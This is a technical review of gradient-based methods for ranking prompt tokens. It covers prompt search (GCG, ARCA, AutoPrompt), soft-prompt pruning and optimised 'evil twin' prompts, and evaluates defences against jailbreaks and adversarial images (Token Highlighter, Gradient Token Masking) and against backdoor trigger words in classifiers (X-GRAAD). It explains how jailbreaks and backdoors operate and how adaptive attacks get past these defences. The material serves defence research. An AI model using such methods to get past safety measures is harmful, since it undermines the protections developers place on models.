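For 50 latents, Cardoso and colleagues sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest, then measured which ones raised the activation. Improvements were almost equally common at all ranks within this shortlist, but the largest were concentrated near the top, so the highest ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. When they sampled tokens from the whole vocabulary instead, improvements were more common among the better-ranked ones.

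This pattern fits the overshoot example. Tokens with extreme estimates tend to lie far from the current token along the gradient, so swapping one in causes a large change, which may be an improvement or an overshoot.

Cardoso and colleagues also tried replacements to which the model assigned high probability in context. Many of these raised the activation even though the gradient had ranked them near the bottom of the vocabulary. They were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, whose effect the gradient evidently underestimates.

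Cardoso and colleagues' comparison of search methods on 486 latents suggests that gradients are more useful when combined with another kind of search. BEAST uses no gradients and builds prompts by adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. GCG reached a higher activation than BEAST on 56.4% of the latents, doing better on those from the early layers and worse on those from the last layers. The researchers' own method, ADAPT, starts with a search similar to BEAST, then takes about half its replacements from the gradient-based shortlist and half from the model's predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the latents and BEAST on 84.0%. ADAPT also keeps separate groups of prompts to avoid getting stuck, so these gains may not come only from mixing the two sources of candidates.

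GCG also beat EPO on 63.2% of the latents, but the comparison was uneven because GCG optimised six prompts independently while EPO also optimised for fluency. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding text that activates chosen latents, describes GCG as effective but notes that it does nothing to make the text fluent. This may matter less than it seems, because in tests by Cardoso and colleagues, stronger fluency penalties lowered the activations GCG reached, and a moderate penalty did not make its prompts easier for people to interpret.

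### Averaging gradients over several tokens

Another way to improve the shortlist is to compute the gradient at more than one point. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, do this in a method called ARCA. To choose a token for one position, ARCA temporarily puts several random tokens v₁, …, v_k there, computes the gradient for each, and scores every candidate v by

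e_v · (1/k) Σⱼ ∇L(vⱼ),

where e_v is the candidate's embedding and ∇L(vⱼ) is the gradient when vⱼ fills the position. ARCA can compute these gradients together in one batch. It then computes the exact objective for the best-ranked candidates, as the other methods do.

Jones and colleagues suggest that averaging may help because it makes the estimate less dependent on a single, possibly unusual gradient and more accurate across the whole vocabulary, since a first-order estimate gets worse with distance from the point where the gradient is computed. Integrated gradients also average gradients over several points, but most of those points are not token embeddings, whereas ARCA uses only the embeddings of real tokens.

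In the overshoot example, the gradient's first component is 1.6 at (1, 0), −4.4 at (−2, 0) and 0.2 at (0.3, 0). The average, about −0.87, gives scores of 1.73 for (−2, 0), −0.26 for (0.3, 0) and −0.87 for the current token, (1, 0), where lower is better. Averaging puts the two candidates in the right order but ranks the current token above both. No linear score could put (0.3, 0) first among these three tokens, because it lies between the other two and a linear score is lowest at one end of a line. The search still needs a forward pass to find that (0.3, 0) is best.

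In one test, they searched for prompts that GPT-2 or GPT-J would complete with the name of a given US senator. They compared ARCA with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that takes a single gradient at the current token. The table gives the average percentage of successful searches.

| Model and allowed tokens | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, any | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2, lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
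| GPT-J, any | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J, lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

Averaging helped in every case, and proportionally most when the search could use only lowercase tokens. ARCA has another feature that matters when a search can change the output as well as the prompt, but it doesn't affect the ranking when the output is fixed, so Jones and colleagues credit averaging with the improvement in fixed-output searches. A third method, GBDA, which adjusts probabilities over tokens instead of choosing tokens directly, never succeeded in more than 5% of searches for senators.

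GCG uses a single gradient, yet it outperformed both ARCA and PEZ in the experiment that *GPT, But Backwards* cites. ARCA's averaging may still help, because GCG and ARCA also differ in how they choose positions. ARCA goes through the positions one by one, while GCG can compare replacements at different positions in the same step. Thompson and colleagues suggest adding ARCA's averaging to methods such as GCG, which would test more directly whether averaging helps.

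## How are gradients used in prompt tuning, and do all the tokens they find matter?

Prompt tuning improves a model's results on a task by changing the prompt without changing the model's weights. Researchers use gradients to find candidate words for the prompt, to adjust prompt vectors that need not match any word, and to decide which parts of a finished prompt to remove. Not every token in the resulting prompts matters. In one set of optimised prompts, researchers could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the model's output. But optimised prompts generally depend more on each of their tokens than ordinary prompts do.

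### Choosing words for a prompt

BERT and similar models learn to fill in hidden words, so a classification task can be written as a sentence with a blank. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used this to find out how much such models know before fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they give the model the review, a few trigger tokens that are the same for every review, and a mask token for the blank. The probability of "positive" is the sum of the probabilities the model assigns at the mask to a few label words, such as "marvelous".

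The trigger starts as a row of mask tokens. To improve one position in it, AutoPrompt takes three steps:

- It computes the gradient of the correct labels' log-probability with respect to the embedding at that position, over a batch of examples.
- It shortlists the tokens whose embeddings have the largest dot products with this gradient, usually 10 or 100 of them.
- It runs the model with each shortlisted token on a second batch and keeps the one that makes the correct labels most likely.

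AutoPrompt repeats this many times and returns the trigger that did best on held-out examples. It uses the gradient to shortlist candidate tokens and forward passes to choose among them, as in the searches for adversarial tokens. The gradient norm doesn't affect the shortlist, because it is the same for every candidate at a position.

On SST-2, RoBERTa reached 91.4% accuracy with AutoPrompt, 85.2% with a prompt that Shin and colleagues wrote by hand, and 96.7% with fine-tuning. The corresponding figures for BERT were 82.3%, 63.2% and 93.5%. The best trigger for RoBERTa was the incoherent phrase "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

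AutoPrompt also got more facts out of BERT, which had to complete statements about 41 relations, such as where a person was born. BERT's first choice was correct 43.3% of the time with AutoPrompt, 31.1% with hand-written prompts and 34.1% with the best single prompts from an earlier automatic method. For the position an athlete plays, the trigger was ungrammatical but included "striker", "baseman" and "defensive".

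A trigger can raise accuracy without expressing the task. Shin and colleagues kept proper nouns and known answers out of the fact-finding triggers so that they couldn't contain the answer. But they report that when the training data were unbalanced, the prompts often just made the most common label more likely. On two datasets about paraphrase and entailment, neither AutoPrompt nor hand-written prompts did much better than chance.

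The length of the trigger made little difference. On fact retrieval, seven tokens gave 43.3% and five gave 42.9%. On film reviews, changing the number of trigger tokens also generally had little effect, whereas using three label words instead of one raised accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa. Some tokens in the longer triggers were probably unnecessary, but Shin and colleagues didn't test this by deleting any.

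### Gradients through written reasoning

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer does not directly follow the prompt. *GReaTer* (Das, Kamoi and colleagues, 2025) therefore takes the gradient of the answer after the reasoning. The method is for small models, which are poor at suggesting prompt improvements in words.

*GreaterPrompt* (Zheng, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes a toolkit that includes the method and outlines how the method works. The model first writes its reasoning for each training question. A further instruction then gets it to state a final answer, and the loss compares this answer with the correct one. The backward pass runs from the loss through the reasoning to the prompt, where it gives a gradient for each candidate token.

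This gradient shows which prompt words would help the model get from the reasoning it has already generated to the right answer. It treats that reasoning as fixed, so it can't show whether a different prompt would have led to better reasoning.

Zheng and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks chosen at random from BBH, a collection of difficult problems. The average score was 56.4 with the standard instruction "Let's think step by step" and 71.6 with GReaTer's prompts. On counting objects, the score rose from 67 to 90. TextGrad, which improves prompts through written criticism from a language model, averaged 58.2 on the same tasks. (Zheng and colleagues give 64.9 in their discussion, but the five scores they list average 58.2.)

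TextGrad normally gets its written feedback from a larger model, but here it had to use the 8-billion-parameter one. The comparison therefore supports the claim that gradients are more useful than a small model's feedback, but it doesn't show whether they are also more useful than a large model's.

### Training vectors instead of words

A soft prompt is a set of vectors that go in front of the embeddings of the input text. Unlike token embeddings, they can take any value. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *XPrompt*, describe the usual way to train them. If X stands for the embeddings of the input, P for the soft prompt and Y for the correct output, training looks for the P that maximises

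log p(Y | [P; X]).

Prompt tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged. Ma and colleagues used 20 vectors with T5, a family of models that take text and produce text. In the version with 3 billion parameters, each vector has 2,048 numbers, so training adjusts 40,960 numbers, equal to 0.0014% of the model's parameter count.

In its simplest form, training moves each vector p a short distance against its gradient g:

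p ← p − ηg,

where η is a small positive number. Since p can move by any amount, the step can be short enough for the first-order estimate to hold. This is a much easier use of gradients than replacing one word with another.

A large gradient here calls for a large update. (In practice, optimisers such as Adafactor, which Ma and colleagues used, rescale the gradients first.) It means that changing the vector would quickly lower the loss, which is different from the vector mattering as it stands. Take a soft prompt that consists of a single number p, with the loss

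L(p) = (p − 1)².

The gradient is 2(p − 1). The table shows what happens as training moves p towards its best value of 1. "Removing p" means setting it to zero.

| p | Loss | Gradient norm | Rise in loss from removing p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 1.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient norm falls to zero while the increase in loss from removing p rises to 1. If two vectors add such terms to the loss and one has reached 1 while the other is still at 0.1, the gradient norm ranks the one at 0.1 first, even though it is less important. Gradient × input is also zero at p = 1, but integrated gradients give −1, because p lowers the loss by 1.

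Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero. Even at an exact optimum, only the average gradient over the training data is zero. Suppose two training examples have losses (p − 0.5)² and (p − 1.5)². The average loss is lowest at p = 1, where the gradient is 1 for the first example and −1 for the second.

When a prompt is made of real words, each word can only be replaced whole, not adjusted slightly. A search for better words can therefore end at a prompt that no single replacement improves, even though the gradients are still large.

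### Pruning a soft prompt

Ma and colleagues suspected that some vectors in a trained soft prompt do harm, and that removing them would improve accuracy. To decide which to remove, they multiply each vector pᵢ by a mask variable γᵢ, which is 1 if the vector stays and 0 if it goes. The score of a vector is

Iᵢ = average over training examples of |∂L/∂γᵢ|.

By the chain rule, the derivative inside the bars is gᵢ · pᵢ, so the score is the average absolute value of gradient × input. This score differs from the norm of the input gradient because it also depends on the vector pᵢ. For token u in the earlier example on direction, the gradient norm is 3, but the mask gradient would be 0.

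Taking absolute values before averaging can keep the scores above zero in a fully trained prompt. In the example with two losses, the mask gradients at p = 1 are 1 and −1, so their average is zero but the score is 1. If both examples had the loss (p − 1)², both mask gradients and the score would be zero. Removing p raises the average loss by 1 in both cases. At an optimum, the score therefore partly measures how much the best value of a vector varies between training examples.

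Taking absolute values also discards the gradient's sign. Ma and colleagues take a low score to mean that a vector contributes little or does harm, but a vector that did serious harm on every example would get a high score.

After removing low-scoring vectors, Ma and colleagues cut each remaining vector into 16 pieces and prune the pieces in the same way. They then reset the remaining pieces to their values before pruning and retrain them. The table gives average scores on seven tasks from SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The results for fine-tuning the whole model come from another team.

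| T5 model | Full soft prompt | Pruned and retrained | Whole model fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million parameters | 78.10 | 81.36 | 84.65 |
| 3 billion | 86.36 | 89.32 | 89.57 |
| 11 billion | 90.76 | 92.64 | 91.97 |

Pruning improved the average score at every model size. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of the soft prompt left after pruning ranged from 71.25% on BoolQ to 1.25% on RTE, a test of whether one text entails another. The RTE prompt kept only 512 numbers, a quarter of one full vector, yet accuracy rose from 89.16% to 92.79%. Ma and colleagues also tried pruning only whole vectors on four tasks with this model. This produced most of the gain, raising accuracy by 1.8 to 3.3 points.

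Part of the improvement may come from selection, because Ma and colleagues tried pruning levels from 10% to 90% and reported results on the same validation sets they used to pick the best version. Some of these sets are small. CB has 56 validation examples, so the rise from 91.07% to 92.85% is one more correct answer.

Control experiments on three tasks give better evidence that the scores are informative. Removing parts of the prompt at random before retraining gave worse results than removing the low-scoring parts, and keeping only the low-scoring parts gave the worst results of any variant. Training a new prompt as short as the pruned one did worse on average than either the full prompt or random pruning.

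Ma and colleagues retrained all these prompts, so the accuracies show how well a smaller prompt can perform after retraining, not how much the original prompt relied on the removed parts.

### Replacing the words of an optimised prompt

For prompts made of real tokens, we can test each token directly. *Prompts have evil twins* did this for the prompts from its search, which imitate ordinary prompts but usually look like gibberish. The search looks for a prompt that makes 100 of the ordinary prompt's outputs likely. The distance between two prompts p and q is

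d(p, q) = average of [log P(output | p) − log P(output | q)],

where the outputs come from p. This estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two prompts produce identical distributions of outputs.

For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil.", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", which had a distance of 3.7 from the original. GPT-4 tried to guess the original from the outputs and produced "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a distance of 19.4. It might seem that only "aerate soil" and "ways" matter in the gibberish version and that the other tokens have no effect.

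To test this idea, *Prompts have evil twins* took 100 optimised prompts and the ordinary prompts they imitate, and replaced single tokens in the first six positions with the vocabulary's "unknown word" token. It then measured the distance between each prompt and its altered version. The replacements generally changed the optimised prompts more than the ordinary ones. On Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2 models, very few tokens in the optimised prompts could be replaced without any effect, so the odd-looking tokens evidently mattered.

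The optimised tokens also affected models that were not used in the search. In the same work, 100 prompts optimised on Vicuna were given to other models, and GPT-4 rated the responses from 1 to 3. Gemini Pro's responses got the top rating for 75 of the prompts, GPT-4's own for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Tokens that only exploited a quirk in Vicuna's gradients would not have transferred so often.

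### Deleting them

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They searched for ten-token prompts that make a model produce one particular continuation when it always picks the most likely next token. The continuations averaged about eight tokens, and the search found 208 such prompts on Pythia-6.9B.

They then deleted each token in turn and looked for a nine-token prompt that still gave exactly the same continuation. If there were several, they picked one at random and tried to shorten it again. This shortened 73.2% of the prompts, by 2.6 tokens on average. Across all the prompts, about a fifth of the tokens were unnecessary.

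Many of these tokens are probably there because the prompt has a fixed length and the search has to fill all ten positions. Digits, punctuation, pieces of code and similar tokens made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens, compared with 24.1% of the remaining ones. Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that longer prompts only had more useless tokens, while shorter ones usually failed to produce the continuation.

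They could almost never delete the last token. It tends to lead naturally into the continuation, as when a prompt ends in "they" and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues." Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the optimised prompts never occur in Pythia's training data, but pairs that join a prompt's last token to the continuation's first are about as common there as pairs in ordinary text.

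### Do the two studies disagree?

They agree that more tokens can be removed from ordinary prompts. Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same deletion procedure to Wikipedia text and removed far more of it than of the tuned prompts. The table gives the average number of tokens removed as a share of the average prompt length.

| Model | Optimised prompts | Natural prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 12% | 57% |
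| Pythia-6.9B | about 20% | 61% |
| Pythia-12B | 29% | 63% |
| OLMo-1B | 12% | 61% |
| OLMo-7B | 12% | 62% |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 4% | 54% |

The natural prompts were about four times as long, so they had more tokens that could be removed. Still, on every model, at least 90% of them lost at least one of their last ten tokens. An optimised prompt thus contains some useless tokens but depends more on a typical token than natural text does, as the replacement test also found.

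The remaining disagreement is over how many tokens in an optimised prompt have no effect. Both studies saw their result in Pythia, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement, but several differences in their methods could.

| | *Prompts have evil twins* | Rakotonirina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim of the search | Match a whole distribution of outputs | Produce one exact continuation |
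| Test | Replace one token with the "unknown word" token | Delete tokens one after another |
| Positions | First six | All ten |
| Sign of an effect | Any change in the outputs' probabilities | A change in the most likely continuation |

The sign of an effect probably matters most. Suppose deleting a token lowers the probability of every token in an eight-token continuation from 0.9 to 0.6. Each is still the most likely next token, so the continuation doesn't change and the deleted token counts as unnecessary. But the log-probability of the continuation falls by 8 · ln(0.9/0.6), or about 3.2, nearly the distance of 3.7 between the soil prompt and its twin.

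How many tokens matter probably also depends on the aim of the search. A prompt that has to reproduce a range of outputs must carry more information than one that triggers a single sentence, so it has less room for tokens that have no effect.

The difference in positions, by contrast, makes the optimised prompts look less dependent on their tokens. A test of the first six tokens often misses the last one, which Rakotonirina and colleagues found to be the most important.

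Replacing a token is also a different test from deleting it. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens in each position of their shortened prompts. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one replacement left the continuation unchanged. Tokens had about 303 such replacements on average, but the median was only 15. A random replacement would therefore change the continuation about 97% of the time, so a test with one fixed replacement is likely to make most tokens look essential. That doesn't explain why replacement disrupted optimised prompts more than natural ones, since both got the same replacement.

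These experiments revealed tokens that must be present in some form but whose identity hardly matters. Rakotonirina and colleagues call them fillers. Deleting a filler changes the continuation, but many unrelated tokens can take its place. Key tokens are at the other extreme, and only a few related tokens can replace them, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". Measuring the effect of deleting a token doesn't show which of the two kinds it is.

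People can partly recognise the difference. After reading a prompt and its continuation, the four researchers marked the tokens that seemed important. Those tokens had a median of 2 harmless replacements, compared with 15 for the others. However, all four researchers agreed on only 63.3% of a sample of 50 tokens.

Findings on word order also appear to conflict. In *Prompts have evil twins*, shuffling the tokens disturbed natural prompts more than optimised ones in nearly every pair on Pythia, but disturbed the natural prompts less in about three quarters of pairs on Mistral. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling either kind on Pythia-6.9B left almost no overlap with the original continuation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.03 for optimised prompts and 0.02 for natural ones, which is too close to zero to tell which kind was disturbed more. Keeping the last token in place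 raised the overlap for optimised prompts only to 0.06, so the order of the earlier tokens matters too.

### How much influence does each token have?

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) deleted each token separately and defined its influence as the distance between the full prompt and the prompt without that token. They took the distance measure from *Prompts have evil twins*. They used 17 models of up to 3 billion parameters, and a small one that they trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens.

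In most prompts, a single token had far more influence than the rest, and the lowest-ranked tokens had very little. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern. The table lists the three most influential tokens in two natural prompts and in the optimised prompts that imitate them.

| Prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural: "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." | full stop, 14.80 | "Tom", 7.65 | "played", 2.13 |
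| Its optimised twin | full stop, 16.23 | "Bee", 2.75 | "dancers", 0.74 |
| Natural: "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." | full stop, 4.00 | "Construct", 2.04 | "book", 1.74 |
| Its optimised twin | "?).", 3.68 | "URL", 2.65 | ":**", 0.77 |

The first two prompts are for the model trained on stories, and the other two are for Pythia-1.4B. The optimised twin of the sentence about Tom has about 20 tokens, so most of them have less than a twentieth of the full stop's influence. When tokens are deleted instead of replaced with the "unknown word" token, many of them hardly matter by the distance measure either. This suggests that the replacement token caused part of the disturbance in the earlier test.

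Punctuation was the most common type of top-ranked token overall, and nouns were the most common type at nearly every other rank. A full stop at the end of a prompt can rank highly both because it is the last token and because it marks the end of a sentence. Without it, a model that reads "together in the grass" may continue the sentence instead of starting a new one, which changes the probabilities of all the outputs. The full stop's influence is therefore a poor measure of how much content it carries, and deleting tokens one at a time can't separate the effect of punctuation from the effect of being last.

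Melamed and colleagues say their results are consistent with the fillers that Rakotonirina and colleagues describe. But the results more closely match the tokens that Rakotonirina's group could delete, because deleting a filler changes the continuation.

Optimised prompts also contain more tokens that are rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned the embeddings of these tokens poorly, and that they give a stronger signal during the search. If so, a token could enter a prompt partly because its embedding is unusual. Melamed and colleagues did not test this explanation, and none of the three studies compared a token's influence with the size of its gradient.

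## Can gradient size locate the tokens behind an attack?

Defences that weaken the tokens with the largest gradients stop many attacks on language models, but this alone doesn't show that those tokens were responsible. A defence can also work by altering so much of the input that the attack fails wherever the important tokens are. The clearest evidence that a defence can locate the right tokens comes from text classifiers with a hidden trigger word, where the defence combines the gradient norm with attention.

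### Token Highlighter

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Successful jailbreaks often make the model begin its reply with an agreeing phrase such as "Sure, here's". Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Token Highlighter*, therefore look for the prompt tokens that most affect the probability of agreement. Their target score is the log-probability of the reply y = "Sure, I'd like to help you with this.", and each token's score is its L2 gradient norm:

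influence of token i = ‖∂ log P(y | prompt) / ∂eᵢ‖

The method selects the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens and multiplies their embeddings by a number β between 0 and 1. The model then answers the altered prompt. Selecting the tokens takes one extra forward pass and one backward pass.

Hu and colleagues applied six jailbreak methods, including GCG, to 100 harmful requests. On Vicuna-7B, Token Highlighter with β = 0.3 lowered the average success rate from 73.0% to 14.2%. The best competing defence that kept the model useful, Gradient Cuff, lowered it to 24.3%. Gradient Cuff also uses a gradient norm, but to reject whole prompts rather than to find tokens. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, every defence brought the success rate close to zero, so the results there are of little use for ranking them. Attacks designed with knowledge of Token Highlighter raised the success rate by at most 10 percentage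 points.

The amount of shrinking matters a lot. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues combined Token Highlighter with Self Reminder, a defence that adds a reminder about responsible behaviour to the system prompt. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to ordinary questions over an older model's.

| β | Successful attacks | Win rate on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
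| No shrinking | 42.7% | 68.4% |
| 0.5 | 36.2% | 65.3% |
| 0.4 | 24.8% | 59.9% |
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 53.6% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 32.8% |

Changing β from 0.4 to 0.3 stopped nearly all the remaining attacks, although the rule for choosing tokens stayed the same. Performance on ordinary questions also fell, because the method shrinks a quarter of the tokens in every prompt, harmful or not.

### Did it find the right tokens?

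Hu and colleagues also shrank randomly chosen tokens, and conclude from the comparison that choosing by gradient makes the defence more effective. So the norm carries some information about which tokens support the attack. The results on ordinary questions don't add to this evidence, because random shrinking also left answer quality almost unchanged.

However, shrinking a quarter of the tokens is a weak test of whether gradient size locates the tokens behind an attack. If an attack depends on five tokens and shrinking any one of them breaks it, a random quarter of the prompt would include at least one of the five about 76% of the time. With ten such tokens, the figure would be 94%. Optimised prompts tend to depend heavily on their individual tokens, so a gradient ranking only slightly better than random would stop most attacks of this kind.

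The norm is also an odd choice for predicting what this defence does. Shrinking an embedding from e to βe is a step of −(1 − β)e, so the first-order estimate of the change in the target score is

−(1 − β) g · e.

This estimate is gradient × input multiplied by a constant. A token can have the largest gradient norm in the prompt and an estimated effect of zero. If its gradient × input is negative, shrinking its embedding should make agreement slightly more likely. Gradient × input is also unreliable, because of normalisation, so it might not have done better than the gradient norm, but the two would have been easy to compare.

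Shrinking an embedding also differs from removing it. Both test models derive from Llama 2, which normalises the input to each block, so shrinking mostly reduces the weight of the word's own vector in later layers relative to what the blocks have added. In the earlier example, where the first block adds (0, 1) to the embedding (1, 0), setting β to 0.3 changes the next normalised vector from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.29, 0.96). The first block's contribution remains, which may be one reason moderate shrinking does limited harm to ordinary prompts.

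Hu and colleagues examined the selected tokens in three jailbreak prompts. In prompts from GCG, which adds an optimised string to the request, all the selected tokens were in the added string. In prompts that another language model had rewritten, the selected tokens included role-playing instructions and a demand to begin the reply with an agreeing phrase. These selections look sensible, but there are only three examples. GCG's strings also contain unusual tokens, and normalisation can give a token a large gradient simply because its embedding is short.

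On ordinary questions, and on harmful ones without a jailbreak, the method selected words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and "?". These tokens mark the text as a request, so they may well affect whether a reply begins with "Sure". But some tokens always rank in the top quarter, so ranking there isn't evidence that a token is malicious.

This matters more for explanation than for defence. IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector* presents the method as a way to inspect jailbreak prompts, and a developer using it that way needs it to select the right tokens. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) accurately classes the method as sensitivity analysis, but sensitivity is not the same as contribution. One could test contribution by ranking the tokens by how much removing each one lowers the probability of agreement, shrinking the same number of top-ranked tokens, and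 comparing the results. Hu and colleagues did not include this comparison.

### When the first output token is predictable

Token Highlighter relies on knowing roughly how the model's response begins when an attack succeeds. Other attacks may aim for any output, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender can instead take the gradient of whatever token the model is about to write first. *Localize and Neutralize* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case in which this goes wrong.

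Vision-language models answer questions about images. An image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, called image tokens, which the model reads alongside the text. An attacker can make the model write text of their choosing by changing the picture, often so slightly that people hardly notice.

To measure the effect of removing tokens, Zhang and colleagues first set a short run of neighbouring image tokens to zero, checked whether the attack still worked, and repeated this along the whole sequence. The attack still worked at most positions, but its success rate fell sharply in a few narrow stretches, so it depended on a small share of the image tokens.

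Ideally, a gradient score for finding the tokens behind an attack would use the probability of the entire output the attacker wants. Using only the first output token needs less computation, but fails when that output starts with a word the model would have written anyway, such as "I". Zhang and colleagues call this token alignment.

For example, suppose an attack succeeds only if the model writes "I" and then a word of the attacker's choosing. The input has two image tokens, a and b, each a single number equal to 1. The logit of "I" exceeds that of its only rival by 5 + a, and the logit of the attacker's word exceeds that of its only rival by 4b − 2.

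| | Image token a | Image token b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, first output token | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Gradient norm, both output tokens | 0.0025 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the attacker's word before removal | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Probability of the attacker's word after removal | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The gradient of the first output token's score ranks token a above token b, although only b affects the attacker's word. This is an extreme example of how the choice of target score can change a ranking.

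### What the theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues express the failure as a theorem. Let τ be the token that the model would naturally write first. For every image token eⱼ,

∇ log P(τ | attacked image) = ∇ log P(τ | clean image) + O(ε),

where both gradients are with respect to eⱼ, and O(ε) stands for a difference at most proportional to ε, the size of the attack's change to the image tokens. The theorem has four assumptions:

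- On the clean image, the model gives τ a probability close to 1.
- The attacker's text also begins with τ.
- The attack moves the image tokens only a small distance, less than ε.
- The log-probability of τ is smooth near the clean image, with bounded second derivatives.

The proof uses a Taylor expansion to show that if the gradient changes at a limited rate and the image tokens move only a little, the gradient can't change much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm mostly reflects ordinary language prediction and gives little information about what drives the later tokens.

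The conclusion goes somewhat further than the equation supports. When τ has a probability close to 1, the gradient of its log-probability on the clean image is close to zero, as noted in the paper's proof. A small change to a nearly zero gradient can still decide which tokens rank highest. If the clean gradient has a norm of 0.001 and the attack changes it by 0.01, the resulting gradient mostly reflects the attack. The theorem limits the size of the change, but doesn't show that the change is smaller than the original gradient.

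The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to text. Replacing a word moves its embedding much farther than the tiny changes possible for an image token, so the third assumption fails. The underlying problem can still occur, because the gradient of the first word may not show what determines the tenth.

### Measuring a hidden state instead

The proposed replacement doesn't use output probabilities. Let h be the vector in the model's last layer from which it predicts the first output token. The score of image token j is

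sⱼ = ‖∂‖h‖ / ∂eⱼ‖,

which measures how quickly the length of h responds to a small change in that image token. The defence, Gradient Token Masking (GTM), sets the 5% of image tokens with the highest scores to zero.

A second theorem states that this score ranks image tokens in the same order as the gradient norm for the attacker's whole text, apart from differences of order ε. It needs stronger assumptions. The attack must succeed, the model must behave almost linearly near the attacked image, and the image must influence the later output tokens mainly through h. The direction in which h must move to change the probability of those tokens must also be close to the direction of h.

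The assumption about influence through h is doubtful for a standard transformer. Later positions attend to the image tokens directly, and they use information from earlier positions only through vectors from below the last layer's output. Once the first output token is fixed, h has no further effect on what follows. It may still contain much of the information that later positions use, which would make the score a useful indicator even if the theorem's assumptions are false.

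The measured gains therefore support the score better than the proof does. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when Zhang and colleagues masked image tokens chosen by each score. The last two rows cover published jailbreak methods that steer the start of the reply, tested on Qwen2-VL-7B.

| Attack | No defence | First-token probability | Length of hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
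| First token differs from the natural one | – | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| First token matches the natural one | – | 30.91 | 24.55 |
| UltraBreak | 71.54 | 13.08 | 7.88 |
| JPS | 97.69 | 31.54 | 20.19 |

The first-token gradient does fail, but only partly. It already prevents most attacks from the two published methods, and the new score stops roughly a third to two fifths of the rest. Far more attacks get through when the first token matches, and the new score stops only about a fifth of those.

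On a broader set of attacks with five goals, GTM lowered the average success rates on three models from 90.5–99.6% to 0–1.6%. Attacks designed to get past it succeeded up to 31.8% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues don't compare their results with masking random tokens, but chance is less likely to explain their results than Token Highlighter's. If losing any one of ten tokens would break an attack, masking a random 5% of all tokens would break it only 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the highest-scoring tokens fall in the narrow stretches where masking stopped the attack, which would have been the most direct test.

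An appendix reports that Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet, a general test of image understanding, fell from 62.3 to 56.8 and its accuracy at recognising very small objects fell from 67.6% to 61.8%, although the main text describes the loss on ordinary tasks as virtually none. In ordinary images too, some of the highest-scoring tokens are evidently useful.

### Hidden trigger words

An attacker plants a backdoor by training a model to produce a chosen output whenever the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a film-review classifier might work normally except that it labels any review containing the meaningless word "tq" as negative. Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves know the trigger, so they can check whether it gets a high importance score.

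Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine two signals in a defence called X-GRAAD. One is the attention that a token receives from all the tokens in the text, averaged over every head and layer. The other is the L2 norm of the gradient of the predicted class's logit. The score of token k is

score(k) = (attention received by k − average) × (gradient norm of k / average).

Each token distributes a total attention of 1, so the average amount received is also 1. A token that receives attention of 3 and has four times the average gradient norm scores (3 − 1) × 4 = 8. A token that receives 0.8 and has ten times the average norm scores (0.8 − 1) × 10 = −2. A token that receives less than average attention therefore can't score above zero, however large its gradient.

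If the highest score in a text exceeds a threshold set on clean texts, X-GRAAD changes one or two characters in the most suspicious token or tokens and classifies the text again. The table gives the range of attack success rates across three datasets and three ways of planting the backdoor.

| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT | 0% | 9.0% |
| ALBERT | 0% | 20.1% |
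| RoBERTa | 0% | 26.9% |
| DeBERTa | 2.1% | 48.5% |

For comparison, 82% to 100% of attacks on BERT still worked after fine-tuning on clean data. X-GRAAD kept BERT's accuracy on clean texts between 90.7% and 95.2%. The success rates of exactly zero are surprising, because a classifier with 92% accuracy would normally misclassify a few positive reviews as negative even without a trigger. They may depend on how Das and colleagues count successes.

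Even so, this is much stronger evidence that gradient size can locate the tokens behind an attack than the Token Highlighter results are. The defence is a kind of removal test, and on BERT, altering the highest-scoring tokens almost always disabled the backdoor. Changing one random word in a 20-word review would hit a one-word trigger only 5% of the time.

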